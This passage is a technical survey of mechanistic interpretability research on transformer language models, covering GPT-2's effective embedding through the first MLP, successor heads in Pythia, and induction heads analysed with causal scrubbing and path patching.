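The team also removed MLP layers by replacing their outputs with averages over sentences with unrelated names. The correct name normally leads the other one by 3.56 logits. Removing the first MLP put the other name ahead, while removing any other single MLP didn't make a large difference. Removing all the later MLPs together gave a lead of −1.1, about as bad as removing the first one alone, so the later layers matter jointly. Since every later component depends on the first MLP, removing it doesn't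 show which of them use its output directly.

Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, tested individual connections in another task. GPT-2 Small tends to complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with numbers above 32. Heads in layers 5 to 9 carry the start year to the end of the sentence, where late MLPs raise the logits of larger years. They replaced the signal along chosen connections with the signal from the same sentence with a start year ending in 01. The heads in layers 5 to 9 received the year information in their value inputs mostly from MLPs 0 to 3 and from first-layer heads 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. MLP 0 did not rely on any first-layer head, so Hanna and colleagues concluded that it depends mainly on the token embedding.

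This supports treating the first MLP's output as a response to one token, but it also suggests that a middle-layer head uses more than this output, since three more MLPs and three heads supplied information about the year. Some of that extra information may still depend on one token. The two versions of the sentence differ only in the start year, so a first-layer head at that position can pass on the difference only by attending to the year or by attending differently because of it.

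McDougall and colleagues then used these observations to define an effective embedding for their study of head 10.7. It is written $\text{MLP}_0(W_E)$ and is the first MLP's output with the first attention layer ablated, so that no other token can affect it.

### Computing it for one token

Take the token "Monday" in GPT-2 Small.

1. Look up its embedding $e_t$, a vector of 768 numbers, and add no position vector.
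2. Skip the first attention layer. The notation $\text{MLP}_0(W_E)$ implies that the MLP receives the embedding and nothing else, which amounts to setting the attention output to zero.
3. Normalise the embedding, using the scale of the embedding itself. In a real text the scale would also depend on the position vector and the attention output.
4. Multiply by the MLP's input matrix and add a bias, which gives 3,072 numbers, one for each neuron. Pass each number through GELU, a smoothed version of ReLU.
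5. Multiply by the output matrix and add a second bias, which gives 768 numbers again.

As a formula, the effective embedding of token $t$ is

$$m_t = W_{\text{out}}\,\text{GELU}\!\left(W_{\text{in}}\,\text{LN}(e_t) + b_{\text{in}}\right) + b_{\text{out}}$$

The column for "Monday" in the output table is then $W_U W_{OV}\, m_t$. In the attention table, $m_t$ can be used on the key side, the query side or both. The head's own LayerNorm comes first, so McDougall and colleagues rescale queries and keys to a length of $\sqrt{768}$, about 27.7. In the output table, rescaling multiplies each column by a single number, so the ranking within the column doesn't change.

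### What to do with the embedding and the first-layer heads

The definition leaves out $e_t$ and switches off first-layer attention, though both choices are optional. In the table, $a_t$ is the combined output the first-layer heads would have if each attended only to the current token, $A_i$ is their actual combined output at position $i$, and $p_i$ is the position vector. The formulas omit normalisation.

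| Version | Vector | Depends on one token only |
|---|---|---|
| MLP output alone | $\text{MLP}_0(e_t)$ | Yes |
| Embedding plus MLP output | $e_t + \text{MLP}_0(e_t)$ | Yes |
| First-layer heads attend only to the token itself | $e_t + a_t + \text{MLP}_0(e_t + a_t)$ | Yes |
| Stream after the first layer, on real text | $e_t + p_i + A_i + \text{MLP}_0(e_t + p_i + A_i)$ | No |

Wang and colleagues used the last version for their copy scores, and McDougall and colleagues used the first. Adding the embedding back makes the output table the sum of the raw-embedding table and the effective one. The attention table becomes a sum of four tables, because the query and the key each have two parts. The two versions give nearly the same result if the first MLP's output has a much larger norm than the embedding, or if the head hardly reads the embedding's direction.

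Switching off attention is the riskier choice. Suppose one neuron in the first MLP receives −1.0 from a token's embedding and 1.5 from first-layer heads when they attend only to that token. With ReLU for simplicity, the neuron outputs 0.5 in that case and 0 if attention is off. Switching off attention would therefore make the effective embedding omit a response that the token alone can cause. But forcing the heads to attend to the current token can also mislead. If on real text they give it only 40% of their attention, and the rest adds nothing, the neuron receives $-1.0 + 0.6 = -0.4$ and outputs 0.

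Some first-layer heads read mainly from other tokens. Kamoda and colleagues found that head 0.7 favours common first halves of split words, such as " sap" before "iens". A version computed from a single token can't include what the head reads from the earlier one, so the effective embedding of "iens" contains only what the model can compute from that fragment. The context-free residual state extends the third version to every layer before the head being studied, and also lets heads attend to the start-of-text token. This state fits head 10.7's keys somewhat better than the effective embedding does.

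In models with parallel blocks, such as Pythia, this problem does not arise for the first MLP. A parallel block gives its attention heads and its MLP the same input, then adds both outputs to the stream. Since Pythia also uses rotary encoding, its first MLP receives only the token embedding, so its output on any text is exactly $m_t$, without any ablation. The input to a later head is a sum that includes $m_t$ along with other terms, such as the embedding and the output of the first-layer heads. In GPT-2, the MLP comes after attention, so $m_t$ only approximates the first MLP's term in that sum.

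### Deleting the embedding from the stream

McDougall and colleagues justify leaving $e_t$ out with an experimental result they credit to Ryan Greenblatt. They ran GPT-2 Small on 3,000 OpenWebText documents of at least 1,024 tokens each. Right after the first MLP added its output, they subtracted each token's embedding from the residual stream at its position, then ran the remaining eleven layers as usual. The average loss over the first 1,024 positions fell from 3.047 to 3.044, so the model did very slightly better without the embedding.

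The rest of the stream can therefore supply whatever the later layers need from the raw embedding. The first MLP's output is the most plausible source, because performance on the indirect object task drops so badly without it. For GPT-2 Small, this is a good reason to prefer $m_t$ to $e_t + m_t$.

Subtracting the embedding does not test $m_t$ itself. The first attention layer and the first MLP had both already read the embedding, and the MLP had also read the attention heads' output. The position vectors and the heads' outputs stayed in the stream, so either the heads or the MLP could have supplied the token's identity. A direct test would replace the first MLP's real output with $m_t$ and measure the loss.

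The experiment also does not show whether one MLP layer is enough. The heads in the greater-than circuit took information from MLPs 1 to 3 as well, all of which still run when the embedding is deleted. A change in average loss also cannot show whether one layer is enough for a particular head.

The slight improvement may come from GPT-2 using the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, since later layers no longer have to counteract the embedding's bias towards repeating the current token. But the stream vector grows so much through GPT-2's layers that the leftover embedding may be too small by the end to matter. A difference of 0.003 gives little basis for choosing between these explanations.

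### Current token or predicted token

The effective embedding also removes the ambiguity in GPT-2's raw-embedding tables between the current token and the predicted one. The key is always $m_t$, but the query is $m_t$ for the current token and the token's unembedding vector for a predicted token, so the two tables can differ.

McDougall and colleagues compared the two on several heads. Head 3.0, a duplicate-token head in the indirect object circuit, attends to earlier copies of the current token. Its diagonal entries rank much higher in their rows with the effective embedding as the query. For head 10.7, they rank much higher with the other query, which suggests that this head attends to tokens the model is about to predict.

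Neither query works for the name movers. Their best median diagonal rank was 561 over all the combinations of query and key vectors that the team tried. This makes sense because a name mover should attend to the name that occurs only once. Four heads in layers 7 and 8 supply the information about which name to avoid, and a vector that depends on only one token can't contain that information. Yet the name movers copy names almost perfectly in the output test, which used the residual stream after the first layer as input. An input model that stops at the first MLP can therefore work for a head's value side but fail for its query side.

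There is also reason to use the first MLP's output in models with separate embedding and unembedding matrices, such as Pythia-1.4B. In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) found that applying this model's unembedding directly to $m_t$ gives likely next tokens instead of the token itself. When they first passed $m_t$ through a trained linear map, the unembedding returned the original token for 97.4% of 1,000 held-out tokens. The effective embedding thus identifies the token very reliably, but along different directions from those the model uses for its output.

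### From Monday to Tuesday

Gould and colleagues used the effective embedding to look for heads that turn one item of a sequence into the next, such as "Monday" into "Tuesday". The path they studied has four steps. The embedding matrix supplies the vector for "Monday", the first MLP turns it into $m_t$, a later head's OV circuit transforms $m_t$, and the unembedding converts the result to logits. For every token at once, this is the table

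$$T = W_U\, W_{OV}\, \text{MLP}_0(W_E)$$

They checked it on eight kinds of sequence: numbers from 1 to 200, number words, ordinals ("first" to "tenth"), days, months, the abbreviations of days and months, and letters. A head succeeds on a token if, in that token's column, the successor has a higher logit than every other member of the same sequence. For "Monday", "Tuesday" must have a higher logit than the other six days, including "Monday" itself. The head's successor score is the share of tokens on which it succeeds, and a head scoring above 50% counts as a successor head.

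The criterion is lenient in that "Tuesday" only needs a higher logit than the other days. A head with random logits would succeed on one day in seven, but on only one number in 200. The score also depends mostly on numbers, which make up 199 of the 290 tokens that have a successor (counting one spelling of each item), so a head that increments only numbers could pass. Gould and colleagues therefore also plot the best heads' scores for each kind of sequence.

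Successor heads appear in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters, though GPT-2 Large has none by this criterion. They are rare within a model. In Pythia-1.4B, head 12.0 scores eight times as high as the next-best head. The table for this head omits the output of the eleven layers between the first layer and the head's own layer, but still ranks the correct successor first for most of the tokens.

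Gould and colleagues tested whether the first MLP does the incrementing and the head merely passes on the result. They ran Pythia-1.4B and GPT-2 Small on prompts that call for a successor, and used the Tuned Lens, a trained linear map that estimates what a model would predict from an intermediate state, to read off predictions right after the first MLP. The successor score was below 1%, and the predictions formed common word pairs, such as "time" after "first" and "morning" after "Sunday". So the successor is not yet available in a form that a linear map can extract for the output, and a later component has to produce it. The test doesn't identify that component, because it reads an early state and does not remove the head.

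### Features for the last digit

A number's effective embedding can itself be split into parts. Gould and colleagues did this in Pythia-1.4B by training sparse autoencoders, small networks that rebuild a vector as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a learned list. For each number, they looked for the feature whose removal most reduced the probability of the number's successor. Numbers with the same last digit tended to share this feature. On average, the most common feature for a given last digit was the top feature for 58.5% of the numbers ending in that digit.

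Averaging over 100 training runs gave ten directions, $f_0$ to $f_9$, called mod-10 features. For example, $f_2$ is present in "2", "32" and "172", and in "February", "second" and "twelve". Putting $f_2$ alone through head 12.0 raises the logits of numbers that end in 3.

Two other methods gave similar results. The team trained a linear classifier to read the last digit from the effective embeddings of numbers up to 500. The classifier's directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.71 with the mod-10 features. It correctly classified 94 of 102 items of other kinds, such as months and Roman numerals, and three of its eight errors were days of the week. Among the 16 first-layer neurons that matter most for incrementing numbers, the most common pattern was a peak at every tenth number.

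The features also allow arithmetic. If $f_5$ encodes the place of "fifth" in its sequence, swapping it for $f_7$ should make the vector behave like "seventh":

$$m_{\text{fifth}} - k f_5 + k f_7$$

The factor $k$ matches the strength of $f_5$ in the original vector. Head 12.0 turns this vector into "eighth". When the new digit was higher than the old one, swaps worked in 89% of cases for the numbers 20 to 29 and in 53% for months. Swaps to a lower digit mostly failed, and for numbers the result was often ten too high. The head's table favours later items over earlier ones. The mod-10 features do not include this bias, so the head must also use something else in $m_t$. The features don't work for days or letters.

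A further experiment shows why a single measure may not be enough to judge such a vector. Gould and colleagues trained two linear maps, one to extract an item's place in its sequence and the other to extract the kind of sequence, and combined the place from one token with the kind from another. On held-out pairs, the combined vector always decoded to the intended token. After passing through head 12.0, it decoded to the intended successor in only 90% of cases, and in 12.5% when the place came from a Roman numeral. The combined vectors therefore differed from real effective embeddings in ways that affect the head.

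### The successor head on real text

A table like this does not show where the head attends. In *Improving Transformers with Dynamically Composable Multi-Head Attention*, Xiao, Meng and colleagues (2024) describe a head that could turn "apple" into "fruit" but has trouble attending to the right noun, and they report seeing such cases systematically. For a successor head, the table does not show whether the head attends to the last number when the text calls for the next one.

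Head 12.0 in Pythia-1.4B apparently helps the model continue numbered lists. Gould and colleagues collected 64 prompts from the Pile, a large text collection, in which the next token continues a numbering, such as "B" after an earlier "(A)" and a new opening bracket. For each head in the model, they replaced its direct contribution to the output with the average of that contribution. The correct token's logit fell most for head 12.0 in all 64 prompts, so this head was the largest direct contributor, though the model might still get some of the answers right without it.

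They also took 128 random passages of 512 tokens from the Pile and looked at where head 12.0 lowered the loss. Cases where the correct next token was the successor of a token the head attended to accounted for 38.2% of the total reduction in loss. Another 28.7% fitted none of the patterns they could describe, and the rest came from three other behaviours.

- Acronyms. After "Generalized Single Step Single Solve" and an opening bracket, the head promotes "GS".
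- Copying. The head promotes an earlier token that it attends to.
- Larger items. The head attends to "first", say, and the next token is "third".

With resampling in place of averages, successors accounted for 33% of the benefit, acronyms and copying for 11% each, and larger items for 10%.

The table's bias towards later items did hint at the last behaviour. The successor score could not have revealed the acronym behaviour, because it only compares logits within a sequence such as numbers or days. Reading whole columns might have helped a little. Gould and colleagues define an acronym case by the last letter, as when the head attends to "Defense" and the next token is "OSD". The column for "Defense" might favour tokens that end in D, but it depends on that one word, so it cannot reflect which acronym the text has just introduced. For this head, the effective embedding let the researchers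 confirm a function they had already thought of, but the score they used would have missed other functions that matter on ordinary text.

### From GPT-2 to newer models

The MAPS study by Elhelo and Geva is the widest check of the effective embedding on the value side. Elhelo and Geva used this embedding for Llama-3.1 8B but got better results without it for Llama-3.1 70B, so passing tokens through the first MLP does not always help, even within one model family.

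There is less evidence about attention tables. McDougall and colleagues repeated their test in GPT-2 Medium, with the unembedding as the query and the effective embedding as the key. The two heads that stood out most were among the three that most strongly lower the correct name's logit in the indirect object task. They also saw weaker signs of the same behaviour in Pythia, but measured it by running the models on prompts rather than using a table.

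*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) cast doubt on how far findings about successor heads carry over. It compared three models with about a billion active parameters each, Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B, on 118 sequences of five items, such as days or numbers. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each MLP layer consists of 64 smaller networks and a router picks eight of them for each token. All three models predicted the next item correctly in over three quarters of cases.

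To find successor heads, Xu selected heads that attend from the last item to that item itself, then replaced the outputs of the top five with averages. As a control, Xu did the same with ten random sets of five heads from the same layers. Changes in accuracy are in percentage points.

| | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the intact model | 78.8% | 80.5% | 76.3% |
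| Top head | 3.5 | 0.2 | 0.15 |
| Top head's attention to the last item | 7% | 98% | 95% |
| Change after ablating the top five | −38.1 | −80.5 | −1.7 |
| Change after ablating random heads (mean ± standard deviation) | −21.0 ± 29.5 | −57.5 ± 18.1 | −21.3 ± 31.7 |

The top head in Pythia gives 91% of its attention to the item before the last one, so it hardly fits the description. In OLMoE, removing the selected heads barely changed accuracy, whereas removing heads that attend to the previous token lowered it by 57.6 points. In OLMo, removing the selected heads reduced accuracy to zero, but all five are in the first layer, where removing random heads does nearly as much damage.

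These results show that the attention pattern is a poor guide to which heads increment, but they reveal less about the path from "Monday" to "Tuesday" that Gould and colleagues described. Their criterion uses only the OV circuit, and in their numbered lists the head attends to a number further back. In OLMo and OLMoE, a first-layer head comes before the first MLP, so it can't be the head on that path. Finding out whether the path exists in these models would require the successor table for their later heads, which Xu did not compute.

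In OLMo, removing five random first-layer heads lowers performance by 57.5 points on average, so later layers evidently depend on those heads' output. The effective embedding leaves out all of that output because it switches off first-layer attention. Some of it may depend on only one token. Head 0.2 gives 98% of its attention to the last item, so its output there depends almost entirely on that item. Letting first-layer heads attend to their own token would keep that output, so this version is the natural one to try in OLMo. Neither Xu nor Gould and colleagues compared it with $\text{MLP}_0(W_E)$.

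McDougall and colleagues report the deletion experiment only for GPT-2 Small, and neither Gould and colleagues nor Xu repeated it. The result could well be different in models with separate embedding and unembedding matrices, because there a leftover embedding does not necessarily push the model towards repeating the current token.

Mixture-of-experts models add a difficulty that GPT-2 doesn't have. In OLMoE's first layer, the router chooses eight experts after attention has changed the residual stream. It may choose a different set for a token's raw embedding than for the same token in a sentence, and a small contribution from the first-layer heads could be enough to cause the switch. The effective embedding would then come from experts that the model does not use on that text.

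## Adding the outputs of earlier attention heads

The effective embedding contains only what one token contributes on its own, but some heads read what an earlier head has copied from another position. An input model for such a head has to add the outputs of a few chosen earlier heads. The most detailed tests use two-layer attention-only models, which have no MLPs to complicate the algebra.

### Three matrix products

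Take one head in the first layer and one in the second. Leaving out normalisation and biases, the first head adds this vector to the residual stream at position $j$:

$$a_j = \sum_m A^{(1)}_{jm}\, W^{(1)}_{OV}\, e_m$$

Composition means that the second head reads this vector on its query, key or value side. Substituting $a$ for the stream vector in the formulas for the score and the output gives a different matrix product in each case.

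| Type | Term | Matrix product |
|---|---|---|
| Query composition | $a_i^\top W^{(2)}_{QK}\, e_j$ in the score | $W^{(1)\top}_{OV} W^{(2)}_{QK}$ |
| Key composition | $e_i^\top W^{(2)}_{QK}\, a_j$ in the score | $W^{(2)}_{QK} W^{(1)}_{OV}$ |
| Value composition | $W^{(2)}_{OV}\, a_j$ in the output | $W^{(2)}_{OV} W^{(1)}_{OV}$ |

Query and key composition can also occur together, with an earlier head's output on both sides of the score.

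Value composition is simpler than query or key composition because two heads in a row act like one. Their joint attention pattern is $A^{(2)}A^{(1)}$ and their joint OV matrix is $W^{(2)}_{OV}W^{(1)}_{OV}$. Elhage and colleagues call this combination a virtual attention head. For example, two previous-token heads in a row carry information two positions forward. Query and key composition change where the second head attends, so no single head is equivalent to the pair.

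To measure how much virtual heads contribute, Elhage and colleagues ran a two-layer model several times with its attention patterns frozen. In one run, they saved each head's output instead of adding it to the residual stream, so each output depended only on the embeddings. In the next run, they added these saved outputs to the stream and saved the heads' new outputs, which included paths through two heads. In the last run, they added the new outputs instead. The difference in loss between the last two runs measures the virtual heads' contribution, which was small. Because the patterns were frozen, the test covers only value composition.

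### Measuring composition from the weights

A large matrix product suggests that the later head reads what the earlier one writes. Elhage and colleagues measure this with the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries:

$$\text{composition score} = \frac{\|M\, W^{(1)}_{OV}\|_F}{\|M\|_F\;\|W^{(1)}_{OV}\|_F}$$

The matrix $M$ is $W^{(2)\top}_{QK}$ for queries, $W^{(2)}_{QK}$ for keys and $W^{(2)}_{OV}$ for values. The score that random matrices of the same shapes would give is subtracted as a baseline.

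Their first diagram of a two-layer model showed only key composition, all of it with one previous-token head. They later found a bug in the software behind it. In the corrected version, the key composition with that head is as strong as before, but two of the second-layer heads also read from a head that attends to the last several tokens.

Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) describe other weaknesses of the score in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*. The score gives most weight to the directions in which a head writes most strongly. Suppose an earlier head writes in two directions, with strengths 10 and 1. A later head that reads only the strong direction scores 0.995, and one that reads only the weak direction scores 0.10, although each shares exactly one direction with the earlier head. Standard preprocessing of the weights also changes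 the score.

Yamagiwa and colleagues therefore compare only directions. Let the columns of $U$ be perpendicular unit vectors that span the directions a head writes to, and define $U'$ in the same way for the directions a later head reads on one side. Their measure, the projection kernel, is $\|U^\top U'\|_F^2$. It ranges from 0 to $d_{\text{head}}$, and if both subspaces are spanned by axes from the same perpendicular set, it equals the number of axes they share. In GPT-2 Small the maximum is 64, and two random 64-dimensional subspaces would score about $64^2/768 \approx 5.3$.

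In a two-layer attention-only model, this measure showed the key-side links from both of the top previous-token heads to the top induction head, while the composition score showed only one of them. In GPT-2 Small, the measure showed strong key-side links from previous-token heads 4.11 and 5.6 to induction heads. On the query side, it showed a link to name mover 9.6 from head 8.10, one of the four heads that supply the name to avoid, which single-token queries lack. Value-side links were harder to interpret, and only one of the top 20 joined two heads with known functions.

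Both measures depend only on the weights. A high score means the later head can read the earlier one's output, but on real text the earlier head may write little in the shared directions.

### The induction head

An induction head needs a different input model on each side. Suppose a tokenizer splits the surname "Kowalski" into "Kow" and "alski", and the name has already occurred once. At the second "Kow", an induction head attends to the earlier "alski" and raises its logit. In the simplest account, its three inputs are:

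- query: the embedding of the current token, "Kow"
- key: what a previous-token head wrote at "alski", which is the embedding of "Kow" multiplied by that head's OV matrix
- value: the embedding of "alski"

If the previous-token head puts all its attention on the previous position, the score is

$$s_{ij} = \frac{e_i^\top\, W_{QK}\, W^{\text{prev}}_{OV}\, e_{j-1}}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}$$

This is key composition, and it still gives a token table. Each row is a current token, and each column is the token before the one that receives attention. For an induction head, both this table and the head's output table should have a strong diagonal, or at least mostly positive eigenvalues. In the two-layer model that Elhage and colleagues studied, all the induction heads scored near the maximum for positive eigenvalues in both tables. The heads also worked on repeated sequences of random tokens, where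 learned statistics about word order could not help.

One layer is not enough, as Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, explain. A head in the first layer computes its score from the two tokens being compared, so the score cannot depend on the token before the source. They tested this by changing the architecture so that each key became a learned mixture of the current key and the previous one:

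$$k_j \leftarrow \alpha\, k_j + (1-\alpha)\, k_{j-1}$$

Ordinary models with at least two layers go through an abrupt change early in training, when induction heads form and the models become much better at using earlier text. Olsson and colleagues found that one-layer models with mixed keys also go through this change, but ordinary one-layer models do not. This is good evidence that ordinary one-layer models don't change this way because their keys lack information about the previous token.

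Induction heads can also work through query composition, and Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of this in GPT-2. An earlier head attends to a previous occurrence of the current token and copies that occurrence's position vector into the current position. The induction head then shifts this position forward by one and attends there. Here the earlier head's output contributes to the query, and the key needs only a position, so a head's attention pattern alone does not establish which input model fits it.

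In a comment on the paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research reported a test that replaced the attention scores of heads in two-layer models with idealised ones. Exact previous-token attention recovered 99% of the loss that ablating the previous-token head would add, so that head does almost exactly what its name suggests. For the induction head, attention to the first token and to exact matches recovered about 65%. Allowing for matches of two consecutive tokens added another 10 percentage points, so the induction head's attention depends on more than one matching token.

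### Scrubbing the simple account

Redwood Research later tested the three inputs themselves with causal scrubbing, which replaces activations that should be irrelevant under a hypothesis with activations from another text. The model has two attention layers with eight heads each, a LayerNorm before each layer and no MLPs. It adds position vectors when it computes queries and keys but not values. The researchers inspected attention patterns and identified head 0.0 as the previous-token head and heads 1.5 and 1.6 as induction heads.

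They used validation texts of 300 tokens from OpenWebText, but scored only those positions where the current token was on a list. To make the list, they compared two simple predictors. The first predicts the next token B from the current token A using only how often B follows A in general. The second adjusts this probability to fit the text so far. If $m$ earlier occurrences of A were followed by B and $n$ were not, then

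$$\ln\frac{P(B|A)}{1-P(B|A)} = \ln\frac{P_{\text{general}}(B|A)}{1-P_{\text{general}}(B|A)} + \beta\,(m-n)$$

With $\beta = 2$, for instance, a general probability of 1% rises to 36% if A occurred twice and B followed it both times. A token went on the list if the second predictor's average loss after that token was lower than the first's by at least a set margin. The filter does not use the actual next token, so it includes many positions where induction predicts the wrong token.

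On these positions the intact model had a loss of 0.160. When the researchers replaced the outputs of both induction heads with their outputs on another random text, the loss rose to 0.213. Every score below is the share of this 0.053 gap that a hypothesis recovers. For each example, all swapped activations came from the same partner text in every experiment, so the choice of partner does not explain differences between scores.

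The researchers tested each side separately before combining them.

- Value: the token embedding comes from the real text, and the output of every first-layer head comes from the partner text. This recovered 90%.
- Query: the same replacement on the query side recovered 51%.
- Key: only head 0.0 receives anything from the real text, and only from the previous position. Its attention pattern comes from the partner text. This recovered 79%.

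With all three replacements at once, the score was 35%, corresponding to a loss of about 0.194. The textbook account therefore explains about a third of what these two heads contribute. The researchers who first described induction heads had guessed roughly this result when the Redwood team told them about the experiment.

### Four refinements

The first refinement adds back the other first-layer heads. Many of them attend substantially to the current token, and the resulting output is a fixed linear function of that token's embedding. An induction head can learn to read this version of the token as well as the original. The researchers therefore let all eight first-layer heads pass the current token to the query and value, and the previous token to the key. The attention patterns still came from the partner text, so they could reflect the heads' general tendencies but not the real text.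 The joint score rose to 62%, and the value side alone reached 97%.

A value-side input built from one token thus works very well in this model, provided it includes what the first layer typically does to that token. With $\bar a^h_0$ for the typical attention that head $h$ gives to its own position, this input is approximately

$$\hat x_j = e_j + \sum_h \bar a^h_0\, W^h_{OV}\, e_j$$

The second refinement widens the window on the query and key sides to three tokens, the current one and the two before it. This could help because a match of two consecutive tokens is better evidence of a repeat than a match of one. The head may also attend more readily to some kinds of source token than to others, which requires the source token itself to be in the key. The joint score rose to 76%. Of the sets of positions the researchers tried, this was the smallest that captured nearly all of the gain.

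The remaining gap was partly due to a flaw in the test. Heads 0.2 and 0.5, and to some extent 0.1, attend to every copy of the current token in the text. If "Democratic" occurs three times, the last occurrence attends to all three. An attention pattern taken from the partner text does not generally favour those positions, and may give the current position only 30% of its attention when the real head gives the copies nearly all of it. The swap therefore weakens a signal that is very reliable on real text. The third refinement leaves these three heads and the previous-token head unscrubbed when computing queries and keys, which raised the joint score to 91%.

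The fourth refinement uses the fact that copies of a token have identical embeddings. Since this model keeps position out of its values, a first-layer head writes the same vector whether it attends to the current token or to an earlier copy. For the queries, the researchers split the output of each same-token head into two parts:

$$\text{output} = \underbrace{W^h_{OV}\, e_i}_{\text{full attention to itself}} + \underbrace{\left(\text{output} - W^h_{OV}\, e_i\right)}_{\text{remainder}}$$

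They kept the first part from the real text and took the rest from the partner text. The keys were the same as in the second refinement. The joint score was 86%.

The 86% result supports a more specific claim than the 91% result. An unscrubbed head can pass on information from anywhere in the text, so the third refinement rules out little about what the induction heads read through those four heads. The fourth refinement discards everything in a same-token head's output except what the current token alone would produce. If the induction heads' queries had relied on anything else from those heads, the score would have fallen sharply. A higher score is not always better, since a hypothesis that scrubs nothing would score 100% without explaining anything.

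Redwood tried one further change to the keys. The previous-token head sometimes skips a token. For example, in "I've", where the apostrophe takes up two tokens, "ve" attends to "I". The researchers marked positions as atypical if the previous token was part of a quotation mark or was "a" or "an", or if the current token was "." or "to". They took the head's attention only from partner positions with the same label. This raised the key score from 91% to 94% and the joint score from 86% to 89%.

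The three-token input need not be too complicated for token tables. If one replaces the borrowed attention patterns with their averages and fixes the normalisation scale, the query and key are both sums over three tokens, each multiplied by a fixed matrix $M$ for its distance $r$ or $s$ from the current position:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\sum_{r=0}^{2}\sum_{s=0}^{2} e_{i-r}^\top\, M_r^\top\, W_{QK}\, M_s\, e_{j-s} + \text{position terms}$$

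This gives nine token tables. The table for $r=0$ and $s=1$ is the simple induction match, and the one for $r=1$ and $s=2$ matches the tokens one position earlier. The three tables with $s=0$ describe how the source token itself attracts attention. Nobody appears to have published these tables for this model, so their accuracy is unknown, but Redwood's scores suggest they would cover most of what the induction heads read.

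### Separate scores and joint scores

In each of the five main versions, the joint score is close to the product of the three separate scores. The products below are calculated from Redwood's figures.

| Version | Query | Key | Value | Product | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 36% | 35% |
| Average first-layer attention | 76% | 86% | 97% | 63% | 62% |
| Last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 77% | 76% |
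| Four heads unscrubbed | 98% | 97% | 97% | 92% | 91% |
| Same-token heads attend to themselves | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% | 86% |

The largest difference is about one percentage point. A possible reason is that each replacement multiplies the head's useful effect by some fraction. If the simplified query and key preserve half of the useful attention, and the simplified value preserves 90% of the useful content, then 45% of the effect remains. But attention passes through a softmax, and loss is not a linear function of logits, so the fractions need not multiply this way. The five versions also share a model, a set of texts and several of their separate scores, so they are far from independent.

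The pattern does not hold under a different measure. In *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023) tested a nearly identical account on what appears to be the same model. They used path patching, which runs chosen paths through the network on the real text and all other paths on another text. They scored every token, not just those on a list, and averaged the absolute change in loss instead of the net change.

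The simple account scored 48.7% for the query, 53.3% for the key, 64.1% for the value and 28.2% jointly. The product of the three separate scores is about 17%. After a refinement that let all first-layer heads pass on the relevant token, the product was 35% and the joint score 48.6%. Both joint scores are higher than the corresponding products. One likely explanation is that the errors overlap, since a wrong value can do little to worsen a prediction that a wrong query has already made inaccurate.

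The scores for the simple value input also differ between the two studies, at 90% and 64%. The studies used different measures and different choices of tokens, and it is not clear which accounts for more of the gap. In both studies, the value side improved a great deal when the first-layer heads could pass on the current token, reaching 86% in the path patching study.

### A second job for one of the heads

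Extending the query and key to three tokens brought the joint score in the path patching study to 55.2%. To find what was missing, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues marked the tokens in sample texts where the simplified model did worse than the original. Many were words that had already appeared in the text, such as a musician's surname or a town's name, whether or not the words before them matched those before the earlier occurrence.

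They concluded that head 1.5 has a second function, which they call parroting. It attends to earlier tokens that tend to recur, such as names, and copies them. An induction key contains the token before the source token, but a parroting key must contain the source token. When they added paths from the source token to head 1.5's key, the joint score rose to 73.5%.

They also compared two subsets of the data before making this change. On tokens where induction helps, the account's error was 0.219, compared with 0.907 for a model whose induction heads received the wrong text throughout. On tokens that repeat an earlier one for any reason, the errors were 0.777 and 1.444. The account explained 76% of the heads' effect on the first subset and 46% on the second. Redwood's token list favours tokens where induction helps, which probably helps explain its higher scores.

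### Vectors that stand for whole words

In the two-layer model, an induction head can use almost the same value-side input for a token wherever the token occurs. That is not enough for some heads in larger models. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) describe concept induction heads, which copy whole words that span several tokens. They studied Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, OLMo-2-7B and Pythia-6.9B.

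To find such heads, they wrote prompts in which random tokens led up to a name or a word such as "waxwing", split into "w", "ax" and "wing". The same random tokens then appeared again, followed by "w". A second version of the prompt had unrelated tokens in its first half, so there was nothing to copy. They took one head's output at the last random token, just before "w", from the first version and inserted it into the second. They then measured the probability of "ax" one position later. A head that copies only the next token should raise the probability of "w" but not of "ax".

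Some heads raised it, mostly in early-to-middle layers. When the researchers replaced a real word with random tokens, the largest effect was at most a third as big, so these heads are not simply copying strings of several tokens. They overlapped little with the heads that scored highest for copying single random tokens.

The attention patterns of concept induction heads suggest that they read information about a whole word from its last token. When a model is about to repeat "windowpane", split into "window", "p" and "ane", these heads attend to "ane", while token induction heads attend to "window". Across the heads of Llama-2-7B, the concept-copying score correlated at 0.44 with attention to the last token of a word. Neither the embedding of "ane" nor its effective embedding identifies the word, so earlier layers must have combined the three pieces and stored the result at the last one.

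Further tests indicate that this stored vector represents meaning more than spelling. Feucht and colleagues replaced the outputs of the top concept heads with averages and asked Llama-2-7B to continue lists of word pairs. Accuracy fell on translations, synonyms and antonyms, but not on verbatim copying. When they removed the top token induction heads instead, the model could no longer copy nonsense but could still copy English words. With 32 of these heads removed, it paraphrased sentences it would otherwise have repeated exactly. Results for Pythia were less clear when the token heads were removed.

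In another test, they ran one prompt that asked for the Italian translation of a Spanish word and another that asked for the Chinese translation of a Japanese word with a different meaning. They moved the outputs of the top concept heads from the first prompt to the second. The model then tended to translate the first prompt's word into Chinese. For instance, if the Spanish word meant "child", the model wrote the Chinese word for "child". The effect was strongest when they moved the outputs of about 80 heads.

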